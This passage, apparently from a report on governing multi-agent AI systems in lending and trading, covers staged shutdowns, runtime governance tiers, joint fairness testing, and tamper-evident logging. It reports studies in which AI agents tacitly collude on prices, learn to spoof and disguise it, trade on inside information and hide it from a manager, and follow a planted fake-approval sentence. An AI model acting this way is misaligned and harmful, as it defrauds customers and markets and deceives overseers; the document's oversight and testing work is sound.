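| Lending | Pricing agent | New loans approach the daily cap | A fixed price table for small loans and a loan officer for the rest |
| Payments | Agent that schedules and sends payments | Payments per minute approach the limit | A program that pays only instalments already due to approved payees and holds everything else |
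| Trading | AI strategy | The position or loss approaches its limit, less the possible overshoot | A program that opens no new positions and reduces existing ones at a set pace |

The analogy is weakest in trading. Aircraft engineers can use physics to work out which states are recoverable, but a trading firm has no guarantee that someone will buy a falling share. In lending, a simple controller that refuses every application would harm good applicants, and the lender would still have to give them true reasons. Holding applications for a loan officer is safer, although the 30-day deadline under Regulation B still applies.

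The simple controller should not depend on the data that caused the problem. A fixed price table would not help if it used the same misread revenue as the pricing agent. Firms also have to test the fallback regularly. In an emergency, Knight's employees went back to older software that contained the fault.

### Stopping in stages

A complete shutdown is rarely the best first response. The lender could give its orchestrator four stages, with thresholds along these lines:

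| Stage | Example trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | New loans reach 70% of the daily cap | A supervisor investigates while the system continues |
| Reduced authority | New loans reach 85% of the cap | The most the orchestrator can release without approval falls from $50,000 to $10,000 |
| Isolation | The document reader's figures fail a check against the original documents | Other components stop accepting its output, and employees enter the figures |
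| Shutdown | New loans reach the cap, or a payment appears that no log explains | The payment service accepts no new payments from any component |

ESMA describes a similar range of responses for trading. A firm may act on a single order, an algorithm's use in one market or for one client, or the whole algorithm. It may also withdraw from the market or use the kill function.

A serious incident should be able to skip the milder stages. If Knight had spent five minutes on each of three milder stages, it would have lost roughly $150 million at its average rate of loss before reaching the fourth. An unexplained payment should trigger a shutdown immediately. As with an agent's authority, stopping should be easier than restarting, so the lender could let many employees stop the system but only a few restart it.

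Isolating one component changes what the others receive. If the lender isolates its fraud checker, the orchestrator will get no fraud flags, which could look just like a clean result. The orchestrator has to treat a missing result as an unfinished fraud check.

### What a stop leaves half done

A lender might shut down its system after the orchestrator has sent a borrower $40,000 but before it has recorded the payment. When the system restarts, the loan will look as if it hasn't been paid out, and the orchestrator will send the money again. On a trading desk, an agent might buy €2 million of shares and plan to sell futures to hedge them. Stopping the system between the two trades would leave the desk with the full risk of the shares.

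RTS 6 addresses part of this problem by requiring a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have other arrangements for managing its outstanding orders and positions. The lender could give each payment a unique reference before sending it and have the payment service reject any reference it has already received. The orchestrator could then safely retry payments after a restart.

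The lender can also choose between stopping all work immediately and refusing new work while current transactions finish. Letting them finish is usually better when the problem is too much volume. When the transactions may be fraudulent, letting them finish is dangerous, so the lender should freeze them and have an employee complete or reverse each one.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes rollback and a way for people to take over among the basic components of an agent system. Rollback can restore a database to its earlier state, but it can't make a fraudster return money or cancel a completed trade with another firm. For actions like these, firms have to rely mainly on checks made beforehand.

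### A framework for runtime governance

In *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (April 2026), Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues propose a way for banks to choose limits and stopping rules for agents. They argue that periodic model reviews are too slow to catch failures that occur partway through a run, and that employees can't inspect every step. They want software to enforce the limits continuously and call in a person when a run approaches or crosses one. The paper draws on an earlier framework for banks that Wang, Singhal and colleagues presented in *MI9*.

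The bank assigns each use of an agent to one of four tiers, based mainly on what the system may do and how much harm a failure would cause. It also considers the system's autonomy, its exposure to outside inputs, and how easily someone could detect and reverse a mistake.

| Tier | Example at the lender | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Drafting a loan officer's notes | Read-only access, with human review before anyone acts |
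| 2. Bounded workflow | Extracting figures from tax returns | Approved tools only, with checks before the agent writes or sends anything |
| 3. High-impact | Supporting credit decisions | Coded rules on the permitted sequence of steps, with authorisation checked at each one |
| 4. Critical autonomous | Releasing funds without approval | No action without explicit permission, separate approval and execution, an immediate stop after any violation, and mandatory rollback |

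The decision to continue or stop a run must come from fixed rules, not from a language model. Szpruch and colleagues argue that a model acting as a checker tends to accept a fluent answer that contains a wrong number. In their design, software checks a series of conditions at each step. It stops a run that has reached its maximum number of steps, sends unverified results for verification, and escalates results with too little supporting evidence.

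The person who takes over a failed run needs different information depending on how it failed. The system may have reached an answer but been unable to confirm it, or it may have run out of steps before reaching one.

The main example is an agent that drafts a credit memo. The agent counts a company's earnings twice and reports a coverage ratio (earnings relative to debt costs) of 2.82 instead of 1.82. A separate calculator catches the error. One document contains a planted sentence saying that the credit committee has approved the memo's release, but the software accepts only an authenticated approval record. The design has no permitted step from an unapproved draft to release.

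Szpruch and colleagues say this construction eliminates entire classes of failures. In theory it does, provided every release has to pass these checks. They acknowledge that gaps in the records would weaken both enforcement and later audits, and that components can interact in ways that testing them separately misses.

The paper includes worked examples but does not test the framework. It has no experiment, no data from a bank and no comparison with other controls. Risk specialists from banks including HSBC, Truist and U.S. Bank reviewed earlier versions, which suggests that practitioners recognise the ideas but not that the framework reduces losses. A companion website, *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, has an interactive demonstration.

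The fourth tier's immediate stop also conflicts with the need to finish some transactions safely. The paper relies on rollback to resolve this conflict, even though it defines the tier partly by actions that may be irreversible. A bank would have to decide where the system can stop each type of transaction without leaving money or risk in the wrong place.

The paper, dated 13 April 2026, treats the requirements of SR 11-7 as binding on agents, but the US guidance that replaced SR 11-7 four days later does not cover agents. A US bank can still adopt the framework, but it would have to set the thresholds itself, including the maximum number of steps and the evidence needed to accept a result. Szpruch and colleagues warn that badly chosen thresholds can slow the work without making it safer.

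## Testing whether components that comply singly also comply together

An operating limit works well for a danger that software can count, such as the dollars lent today. Some harms are harder to catch because they don't appear in any single decision. Suppose the lender approves immigrant owners less often than other owners with equally sound businesses. No individual loan file shows this, and each component may have met its specification. The gap in approval rates is a joint outcome, a result that a firm can measure only across components or decisions and will find only if it looks.

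### How every check can pass while the result fails

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who proposed ARIA, prove by example that a system's components can together break a constraint on the joint outcome even when each component passes its own check on every decision.

Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has thin files, meaning short credit histories, so the lender's estimates for that group are less certain. A cautious credit scorer subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty:

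adjusted score = estimated quality − penalty × uncertainty

The scorer approves everyone whose adjusted score reaches a threshold. Its own check covers only procedure, requiring that two applicants with the same adjusted score receive the same decision. The scorer always passes because it applies one threshold to everyone.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the effect can be. Suppose estimated quality follows a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that the penalty is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.35.

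| | Ordinary files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Amount subtracted | 0.09 | 0.195 |
| Average adjusted score | 0.41 | 0.305 |
| Share approved | 62% | 41% |

The gap is about 21 percentage points, although the groups are equally good risks. If the lender allows a gap of at most 5 points, it fails its own limit even though the scorer complies fully when tested alone. The lender would have to cut the penalty to about 0.08 to meet the limit.

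### Whether the problem needs several components

The example proves the proposition, but the number of components has little to do with it. One scorer would produce the same 21-point gap as 200 identical scorers. The local check misses the gap because it examines procedure, not the outcomes that the joint constraint covers. A lender with a single scoring model could fail in the same way and could find the problem by comparing that model's approval rates.

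De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call their result deliberately modest. It shows that passing local checks doesn't logically guarantee joint compliance, but it doesn't show that every group of agents will fail. They attribute the thin-file case to shared signals and uneven data quality, and don't treat it as evidence that agents behave strategically.

A different example makes a stronger case for joint testing. Suppose the lender does check outcomes, and lets each component's pass rates differ by up to 5 points between two groups. An application has to pass the document reader's completeness check, the fraud checker and the credit scorer. Each of the three passes 90% of one group and 86% of the other, a gap of 4 points. If their refusals are independent, the gap for the whole workflow is:

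0.90³ − 0.86³ = 72.9% − 63.6% = 9.3 percentage points

Every component now passes an outcome check, but the workflow's gap is still almost twice the permitted size. Testing the components one by one can't detect this, because the combined gap depends on how far their refusals overlap. If all three refused the same people, the gap would stay at 4 points. Correlated errors make a vote less informative, but here they would keep the gap smaller. Gaps can also cancel out when successive components favour opposite groups.

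Unequal outcomes are one of six types of failure in ARIA's taxonomy. The examples below apply each type to the lender or a trading desk.

| Type | Example | What a tester would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Small gaps at each stage add up to a large one | Approval rates for the whole workflow |
| Interaction | Trading agents learn to avoid competing with each other | Prices, and the timing of orders |
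| Shared environment | Several scorers respond to the same loss figures by refusing the same kind of business | Changes in the mix of loans after a common signal |
| Information between agents | One agent writes a guess in a shared file and another treats it as fact | Messages, memory and shared data |
| Permissions | One agent edits the payee and another pays | The full chain of permitted actions |
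| Accountability | Nobody can explain or answer for a refusal | Gaps in the records and in the list of owners |

One incident could belong to several of these types, but the list is useful to a test team because a workflow that treats every group equally could still pay a fraudster.

### ARIA's two simulations

In the first simulation, 200 credit components assess two equally creditworthy groups, whose uncertainties are again 0.30 and 0.65. The components all receive the same signal about losses on the loan portfolio and become more cautious over 400 steps. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with different random numbers. On average, the gap in approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41, about eight times the chosen limit of 0.05, without any violation of a local check. The starting gap was smaller than the 21 points in the worked example because the gap depends on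 the threshold and the spread of scores, which are invented in that example.

With joint monitoring, the gap stayed at 0.052. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, the simulation reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess.

The set-up almost guarantees this contrast. Each update raises a component's penalty by about 0.012 on average, so the gap has to widen unless something corrects it. The monitor has direct access to the gap, without having to guess which group an applicant belongs to, so almost any sensible correction would work. The simulation also leaves out the correction's drawbacks, such as extra defaults or delays for customers. The researchers acknowledge that their containment rule is idealised and that the result doesn't estimate real effects on credit.

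The second simulation tests an early-warning indicator called M₂, which compares the decisions a system makes with the decisions the firm expected:

M₂ = 1 − D/log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Let P be the observed share of decisions in each category, Q the expected share, and M the average of P and Q. Then, adding up over all the categories:

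D = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

If the observed and expected shares are identical, D is 0 and M₂ is 1. If they have no category in common, D is log 2 and M₂ is 0.

M₂ depends heavily on the choice of categories. Suppose the lender expects to approve 60% of applicants in each of two equally large groups, but actually approves 70% of one and 50% of the other. Overall approvals are still 60%, so M₂ stays at exactly 1 if the lender counts only approvals and refusals. If it counts them separately for each group, M₂ falls to about 0.992. With enough decisions, a statistician could tell that fall from chance, but a risk committee would learn far more from the 20-point gap in approval rates.

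The simulated system chooses among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. In half of the 200 runs, its behaviour drifts. For the first 70 steps of the drift, only the mix of permitted actions changes. The prohibited action then becomes more common, and a violation occurs when its share passes 10%. Both M₂ and a count of prohibited actions detected the drift, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. The median warning came 65 steps before the violation with M₂ and 12 steps before with the count.

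Most of that advantage probably comes from the 70 harmless steps, during which the count had nothing to detect. M₂ would not have this head start if a system went straight to the prohibited action. In the drifting runs, every harmless change was also the beginning of a violation. But a real lender's decisions change for many innocent reasons, such as a seasonal rush of applications from shops, and M₂ could raise a false alarm each time. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues don't claim that M₂ is generally better, and they propose to test it against simpler methods on real systems.

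### Bias in groups of language models

The ARIA components are formulas, so they can't show what happens when language models discuss an applicant. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, by researchers at Visa and the University of Manchester, tests this with 20 systems of three models each, drawn from ten models by five suppliers. Twelve systems predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000, and eight predicted whether each of 763 German bank customers was a high credit risk. The models discussed each case until they all agreed, for at most five rounds. They either saw each other's answers as they went along or each wrote a draft alone first.

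The researchers compared results for men and women. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the systems that predicted income.

| Models | Gap for each model alone | Gap after discussion, in the two formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
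| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

Discussion made the first group more biased than any of its members and the second less biased than any of its own. Across all the systems, the typical effect was a small improvement over a single model. The median change in the accuracy gap was a fall of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. But the increases in the gap were much larger than the decreases. At the 95th percentile, the gap grew by 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data, and at the 99th it more than doubled.

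These extremes are less certain than they look. With 20 systems, the percentiles come from a few dozen comparisons, so the 99th percentile is close to the single worst case. A percentage change can also be huge when the original gap is tiny. The 2.4-point rise from 10.9 to 13.3 may reflect very few people: if about a third of the 488 were women, as in the full dataset, changing the decisions for four women would be enough to cause it. The study also measures gaps in accuracy and error rates, not in approvals, and covers only two old public datasets. It gives good reason to test the group as a whole, but it is a poor guide to how often a lender would find a serious problem.

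The direction of the agents' biases probably matters too. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used prompts to make agents favour one group. When all the agents had such prompts, the system's bias could exceed the sum of the agents' separate biases. The researchers planted the bias, so the study is a stress test and doesn't measure how biased ordinary agents are.

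### Agents that keep prices high

Joint failures can also involve several firms. In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without any agreement. Each firm's compliance team could read its own agent's instructions and find nothing wrong.

In an early study of language models, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions pushed them higher still. When the researchers inserted reasoning about avoiding price wars into an agent's notes, the agent set higher prices, which suggests that such reasoning was part of the cause. In an August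 2026 revision, they report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the GPT-4 they began with.

Trading raises the same concern. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises 2025 work in which simulated traders learned by trial and error. The traders earned profits above the competitive level by under-reacting to what they knew, which made prices less informative and trading harder for everyone else.

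In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models play five buyers and five sellers of metal. Each lot was worth $80 to every seller and $100 to every buyer, so the competitive price was $90. They varied whether the sellers could message each other, whether an overseer read the messages, and whether a chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins.

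| Conditions for the sellers | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Messages | $90.52 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 |

The effect of messages alone is uncertain, since the margins of error overlap, and sellers who could send messages earned less in total. The effect of pressure is much clearer. Once the chief executive had demanded higher margins, the overseer made almost no difference, even though the sellers had been told that colluders would lose their licences. A firm should therefore test its agents with the targets and incentives it will give them, because a test with neutral instructions could miss the problem.

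A high price doesn't prove collusion, however. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), simulated markets of language models were worse than human markets at settling on the competitive price, and collusion is only one possible reason. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats. They test for punishment by copying a simulated market partway through a run. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price by 10% for one round and keep the random numbers the same. They compare the rival's behaviour in the two versions. If the rival cuts its price by more than ordinary competition would explain, and the first agent loses money by cheating, the agents are enforcing high prices.

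In one experiment, two pairs of small trained models charged the same prices and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. One pair ignored a price cut completely while the other matched it in full, so only the second pair was enforcing the high price. This enforcement was fragile and appeared in four of nine training runs with the same design.

None of the language models that traded without special instructions punished a rival. Some still produced cartel-like figures, mostly because they followed crude rules that ignored market conditions. Tran and Yu also weaken part of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which is consistent with punishment. But a model instructed to consider only the current round, and which therefore had no reason to punish, produced the same pattern.

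Customers pay too much in either case, but a firm can correct an agent that misreads its market, whereas enforced collusion may continue until someone changes how the agents respond to each other. Tran and Yu's test is practical for a firm that can copy its agents and run them in a simulated market. It would miss a strategy that punishes only repeated or very large price cuts, and the models they trained were far smaller than those a bank would use.

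Using models from different suppliers does not reliably prevent collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets in which inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek acted as the four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT none. The GPT sellers weren't competing either, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and lost customers. When models were mixed, markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets they combined, and markets that included Claude were less collusive. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which instructions not to collude had no effect but outside enforcement did.

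All of this evidence comes from simulations. A November survey of research on trading agents, in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found no study that records coordination across firms in a live market. The evidence on herding, in which traders copy each other, is mixed. In Federal Reserve experiments, language models herded less than people did, but another study found that they largely copied any analyst rating they were shown, even a fake one. *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends treating market simulations mainly as a source of hypotheses. For now, they are better for designing tests than for estimating how much collusion there is.

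### Spoofing and layered supervision

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so as to move the price. For example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders, waits for other traders to lower their prices, buys from them and cancels the sell orders.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) uses spoofing to illustrate a plan for supervising trading agents. It draws on earlier simulations in which agents discovered spoofing on their own. In one, a trader told only to maximise profit learned to spoof, provided it could place and cancel orders. Researchers reduced the spoofing by discouraging it during training. In another, a model learned to disguise spoofing as market making, the legitimate business of offering to buy and sell at the same time. When researchers trained a second model to detect the disguise, the first eventually made markets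 without spoofing.

The plan has four layers.

| Layer | Who runs it | What it does about spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation beside each model | The firm | Compares one agent's orders with known patterns and discourages a match |
| Firm-level governance | The firm | Combines orders from all the firm's agents |
| External regulation | Financial regulators | Looks for patterns across firms, and for effects on prices and volatility |
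| Independent audit | Outside auditors | Provides assurance that doesn't depend on the firm |

The firm-level layer matters most for a desk with several agents. If one agent places and cancels the sell orders while another buys, a monitor that covers only one of them would capture only half of the scheme. If the two agents belong to different firms, even complete records from one firm would not be enough to detect it.

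Kurshan and colleagues haven't tested the plan. Their case study only describes where existing detectors might fit, although the abstract says it shows how the layers quarantine harmful behaviour in real time. The earlier simulations support some of the parts, but not the combination. The external layer also depends on many firms sending regulators comparable, anonymised data, which would take much more than good software.

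More recent evidence suggests that capable models don't routinely spoof when they have legitimate work to do. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions in which Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 either bought a set quantity of shares or acted as market makers. No session triggered a spoofing alert. Every alert was for a self-match, in which an account trades with itself. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without controls, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a reminder about conduct. A desk with several agents on one account could have the same problem more often, since one agent may not know what orders another has already placed.

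The study also illustrates why a firm should count blocked attempts. When software rejected any order that would match one of the account's own, self-match alerts fell to zero, but Sonnet still submitted 16 such orders. The wider set of controls also reduced Sonnet's completed trading as a market maker by about 15%, so a useful test has to record lost business too.

### How the lender could run a joint test

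The lender should choose the joint outcome to test, and set its limit, before anyone sees the results. For example, it might require that approval rates for two groups of similar applicants differ by no more than 5 percentage points. US federal agencies no longer pursue disparate-impact claims, but states and private plaintiffs still can. Other workflows need other outcomes, such as the total exposure to one borrower or the number of payments to unreviewed accounts.

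The sample has to be large enough to detect a breach. With approval rates near 60%, the lender needs about 1,500 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap. If one group has 300 applicants and the other 2,700, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 6 points. Many lenders also don't know their applicants' ethnicity and have to estimate it, which makes the result even less certain.

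Next, the lender runs past applications through the complete workflow in a test environment that can't send offers or money. The test environment should use the same models, instructions, coordination rule and limits as the live system. The lender should run each application several times because agents can take different steps on the same file. If any component adjusts to recent losses, the lender should also simulate months of operation. ARIA's gap grew gradually, so a one-day test would have missed most of it.

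If the workflow fails, the lender can remove one component at a time to find out why. Switching off the fraud checker might leave the orchestrator waiting for it, so the tester replaces the checker's output with a neutral one, such as a pass for everyone. The three-stage workflow from earlier would give these results.

| Components still making decisions | Approved, first group | Approved, second group | Gap |
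|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 63.6% | 9.3 points |
| Any two | 81.0% | 74.0% | 7.0 points |
| Any one | 90.0% | 86.0% | 4.0 points |

Removing any one component narrows the gap by only 2.3 points and leaves the workflow over its limit, so no single component accounts for the gap. The three reductions add up to about 7 points, not 9.3, so the lender can't divide the whole gap among individual components. Five components have only 32 combinations, and the lender could test them all. The comparisons are fairly precise because the same applicants go through every version.

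The lender should also test the workflow with a wrong output instead of a neutral one. TradeTrap, a study described by Ren and colleagues, altered one part of a trading agent at a time. Small changes to the agent's records led to very concentrated holdings and large losses without triggering the risk controls. In another study, attackers who compromised the risk manager in a team of trading agents reversed its decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible. At the lender, a tester could multiply one applicant's revenue by twelve and see whether any later component flags the error.

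Finally, the lender needs a way to notice when the live system begins to behave differently from the one it tested. Before adopting an indicator such as M₂, it should try simpler methods on the same data. One is a cumulative sum, which adds up small departures from the expected rate and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It is good at catching a slow decline that looks unimportant on any one day. Another is the population stability index, which banks already use to check whether their applicants or scores have changed:

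index = Σ (observed share − expected share) × log(observed share / expected share)

In the earlier example, where approval rates moved from 60% in both groups to 70% and 50%, the index is about 0.04. Banks commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable, so this test would not flag the 20-point gap. Comparing the two approval rates directly would reveal it. General drift measures are more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for.

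To compare the methods fairly, the lender should set them all to the same false-alarm rate and include periods of harmless change, such as a new marketing campaign or a seasonal rush. It should then count how many days before a known problem each method gives a warning. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept this standard for their own indicator and say that ARIA should be revised or narrowed if M₂ adds nothing to the simpler tests.

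## Keeping records and assigning responsibility

Joint tests cover thousands of applications at once, but a refused applicant, an auditor or a court usually asks about one. To answer, the lender needs records, made when it processed that application, that show what each component did, which rule combined the results, and who could have stopped a mistake.

### What to store about one decision

In the earlier example, the lender refused a bakery over a mismatched address and a middling credit score. To reconstruct the refusal, the lender needs these records.

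| Record | What it contains for the bakery | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The exact version and settings of every component, including rented models | Whether a later replay uses the same system |
| Prompts | The full instructions each agent received, including text that software added | Whether the wording influenced the result |
| Retrieved data | The tax return, the bank statements and the address register entry, with sources and times | Whether the facts were right and available that day |
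| Messages | The address that the document reader passed to the fraud checker | Where an error entered the workflow |
| Tool calls | The register lookup, its inputs, its result and any failed attempts | Whether the component made the check it reported |
| Permissions | What each component could do at that moment | Whether anything exceeded its authority |
| Coordination rule | The weights, the pass mark and the rule's version number | Whether the total was right |
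| Human actions | Who reviewed the file, what she saw, what she changed and how long she took | Whether the review was real |

Each entry needs the application number and its place in the sequence, or nobody can join the five components' logs afterwards. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) also recommends keeping every retry separate from the attempt before it, because a later success can hide an earlier failure.

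Research systems rarely keep such a complete record. Ren and colleagues looked for five elements in studies of trading agents: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the model version, the link from each order to its intent, and any human intervention. The most complete study recorded three of the five. Reasoning was among the most common records, and human approvals were among the rarest. Even with logs, finding the cause of a failure is hard. In one test that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed multi-agent runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

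### Finding the reason for a refusal

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal must accurately describe the factors it considered. If a lender uses both a credit score and a separate judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. The CFPB had loan officers in mind, but the principle suits a system with several components.

Suppose the lender combines two scores from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.6 on credit and 0.4 on the fraud check, and a pass mark of 0.70. The bakery's total is:

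0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.664

One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those averages are 0.62 for credit and 0.84 for the fraud check. The bakery did better than the average on credit and much worse on the fraud check, so the principal reason is the mismatched address. A language model that wrote the notice from the whole file might well have cited the middling credit score, a plausible but false reason.

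The stored messages may also reveal that the lender refused the bakery because of its own mistake. If the document reader took the address from an old tax return, the notice would still describe the lender's reasoning accurately. The lender could find the error only by comparing the document reader's message with the documents. If it had kept only the two scores, neither the lender nor the bakery would know what to correct.

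### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

When an agent explains a decision, it generates more text, which need not match what produced the decision. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 trade shares under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs, the model traded on that information, and it usually concealed this from its manager. In another study, of financial classification tasks, models' explanations misidentified the inputs that had driven their answers.

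A better test is to change one input and run the decision again. If the lender replaces the bakery's fraud score with 0.84, the total rises to 0.78 and passes. One recalculation is enough for a weighted average. If a language model makes the decision, the lender has to run both the original and the changed input many times, because the model may give different answers to the same input.

The lender should still keep the explanation, because a loan officer may have read it before approving the refusal. Ren and colleagues would accept a readable account of a decision if every statement in it cites a record that the agent can't alter. They propose that an AI auditor draft these accounts from protected records and that a person sign off on the findings.

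### Why a replay may give a different answer

An auditor can check a refusal from a conventional credit scorer by running the credit application again, because the same inputs give the same score. A language model may give a different answer, because it builds its answer one piece of text at a time, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls that randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely next piece.

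A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the calculations. If two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

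Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models a total of 480 times on three financial tasks: answering questions from company filings, writing client summaries and turning questions into database queries. At temperature zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical answers every time. On the questions about filings, two larger models did so 75% and 56% of the time. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so 12.5% of the time, though with 16 runs per condition the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%.

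They concluded that the small models suit all regulated tasks and that the largest does not comply. This overstates the evidence, because five models are too few to establish a rule about size, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Exact wording also matters less for a loan decision than for a database query.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compares the decision with the steps behind it. It tested two models on 100 invented cases, half of them compliance alerts and half data errors, and ran each case three times. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for the case.

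| Model | Same decision | Same tools in the same order | Same tools, inputs and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible figure is 33%, so the last column shows very little repetition. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same tools in the same order each time and always escalated the problem to a person. But in one run it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. The difference did no visible harm there, but at the lender it could mean that one run checked the bakery's current address and another did not.

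The number of replays also matters, because a supplier that reports perfect agreement over three replays has shown much less than one that reports it over eight. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, the chance that all replays agree is 73% with three replays (0.9³ + 0.1³) but only 43% with eight.

An auditor also has to choose between two kinds of replay. In a live rerun, the agents call their tools again, so a changed address register could change the result. In a frozen replay, software supplies the stored responses from the original day, which separates changes in the agents from changes in the data. A frozen replay needs a rule for tool calls that the agents did not make the first time, because those calls have no stored response.

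If the supplier has withdrawn the original model, neither kind of replay can repeat the decision. The lender should therefore treat the original records as its main evidence and use replays to find out how stable the decision was.

### How long to keep the records

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires US brokers to keep their main ledgers for six years and their order records and business communications for three, with the first two years of each in an easily accessible place. Since January 2023, brokers that store records electronically can use either storage that nobody can overwrite or an audit trail that lets them recreate any record that someone changed or deleted.

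EU investment firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. They must also keep recorded calls and messages about client orders for five years, which a regulator can extend to seven. The regulator must be able to reconstruct each key stage of a transaction and see any correction alongside what the record contained before it.

Ren and colleagues point out that neither Rule 17a-4 nor the EU AI Act settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved text, memory changes and reasoning as records. Both were written with people and conventional software in mind. The Act requires firms to keep logs for at least six months. Rule 17a-4 covers internal communications about a broker's business, so a cautious broker would probably keep messages between its AI agents.

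Regulation B requires the hypothetical lender to keep a small business's application for at least 12 months after notifying the applicant. For a business with more than $1 million in revenue, the minimum is only 60 days, unless the applicant asks for written reasons or for the lender to keep the file. But an applicant can sue for up to five years. A lender that deleted the bakery's file after 12 months would comply with the retention rule but might have no evidence to defend itself.

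Keeping everything is risky too, because the records contain bank statements and other personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, encrypts the sensitive content and erases it when the retention period ends. The log keeps the outcome of each decision and a hash of the erased content, so an auditor can still confirm that nobody removed an entry.

### Making changes to a log visible

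If an employee could quietly edit the log after the bakery complained, the log would be poor evidence. A hash chain makes such edits visible. In aiAuthZ, the hash of each row comes from three things:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ)

H is the hash function, n is the row number, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous row. Shortened to four characters, the hashes for the bakery's refusal might work like this:

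1. The fraud checker flags the address. The software writes row 41, which includes the hash of row 40, and calculates a hash for the new row: 7c1e.
2. The orchestrator refuses the loan. The software writes row 42, which includes 7c1e, and calculates the next hash: b30a.
3. A month later, an employee changes row 41 to "address matches". The correct hash for row 41 is now e95d.
4. An auditor recalculates the chain. Row 42 still contains 7c1e, so the two rows no longer fit together.

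An employee with full control of the database could recalculate every hash after row 41, and the new chain would look valid. She could also delete the last few rows without breaking the chain. To guard against this, the lender can send the latest hash each day to someone outside its control, such as its external auditor. A rewritten chain would no longer match the auditor's hash.

A hash chain protects only the entries it contains. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an agent's own harness. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log outside the harness flagged all 28. Digital signatures have the same weakness, because leaving out an action does not affect the signatures on the other entries.

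Comparing repeated runs does not reveal missing entries either. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the records still agreed perfectly because they all had the same gap. A check for required tools found the deletion in 24 runs, and comparing the records with a second log, made where the tools ran, found it in all 48. The lender should therefore have its payment service, the address register and its email system keep their own logs, and should regularly compare these with the agents' log.

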